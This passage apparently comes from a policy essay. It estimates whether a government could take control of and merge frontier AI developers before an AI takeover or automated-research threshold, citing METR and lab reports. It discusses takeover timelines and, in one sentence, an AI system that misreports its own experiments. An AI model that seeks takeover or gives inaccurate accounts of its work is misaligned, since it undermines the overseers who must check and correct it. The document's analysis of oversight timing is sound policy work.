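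Triggers may also become more likely as AI improves. If the rate starts at 0.03 and doubles every year, the chance of a takeover within three years is about 26 per cent. If integration takes a year, the chance of a takeover that also finishes within that period is 12 per cent. More than half of the takeovers would therefore finish too late, compared with less than a third at a constant rate of 0.06. A forecast that the government will probably step in eventually is poor evidence that it will do so soon enough.

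Advance planning would change two of the model's inputs. It would shorten the integration time and probably raise the rate at which governments act, because officials with a tested plan would be more willing to intervene.

AI could also speed up the government's work. Staff at OpenAI report that coding agents are especially good at fixing faults in research infrastructure, and merging two laboratories would involve much of this work. Agents could also draft orders and compare contracts. They could do less to speed up a court or to help when researchers didn't want to work together. But the same tools would speed up the developers. If AI halved both the three years to the threshold and a two-year integration, the period in which the government could usefully start would shrink from a year to six months, so its chance of finishing in time would fall from 6 to 3 per cent.

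The model also leaves out a freeze on development during integration. If all relevant training, at home and abroad, stopped on the day the government took control, the government would only have to act before the threshold, however long integration took. This gives a 16 per cent chance of acting in time with three years left and 6 per cent with one.

### The case that the state will be too late

In December 2026, OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher was about 16 months away. Google needed half that time to produce a model after combining two laboratories it already owned. If a government started immediately and merged developers as quickly as Google did, it would have roughly eight months to recognise the danger, choose a plan and take legal control, provided there were no serious lawsuits or resignations. It would have less time if the AI Futures Project's earlier date is right.

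Officials may also be slow to recognise what is happening. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, though METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. The review came out 113 days later, on 5 November, and even with extensive access to private data METR could not determine whether the models had crossed the threshold. The government may have heard about the possible crossing earlier, but it would have faced the same doubt.

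Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is getting harder. A common measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. In January Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best model would reach about 24 hours on software tasks by the end of 2026. Within two months a new model had reached an estimated 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra discusses her mistake in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). If full-time specialists can be this far off, a president might wait for clearer evidence and get it only when it is too late to intervene.

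A government that acts late might not gain enough time by freezing domestic training either. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the finished model. American officials would then be reluctant to stop training for the months that a merger would take.

### The case that it will not

The strongest counterargument starts from AI systems' weak results on independent research. A system that gets 15 per cent of the way to one published technique, then misreports its own experiments, still needs good human researchers to check it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six leading models did Epoch's own work tasks to the standard Epoch sets for an employee. Progress on well-defined tasks could continue at double speed while research with unclear goals improved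 much more slowly. Transformative capability could then be many years away, and governments would have time for almost every action in the table.

Even after AI automates research, it may take years to change the economy or military power. Companies and armed forces have to buy equipment, change how they work and learn in which situations the systems fail. Officials who had not acted by the time research was automated could still act before these wider effects arrived, but a merged project would then start with far more dangerous models.

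The companies may also cooperate. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI wants the law to require developers to report publicly how far AI has taken over their research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much research AI does, how well people oversee its agents and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators verify these figures. Such reports could shorten recognition from months to weeks, and a company that wanted a slowdown would be less likely to fight one in court.

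The argument is convincing for a government that wants to stop or slow training, since it can already pressure a company quickly. It is weaker for a government that wants a working merged project within two years. Such a government would probably first have to freeze frontier training for at least eight months, whereas the June 2026 controls on Anthropic's two models lasted 18 days.
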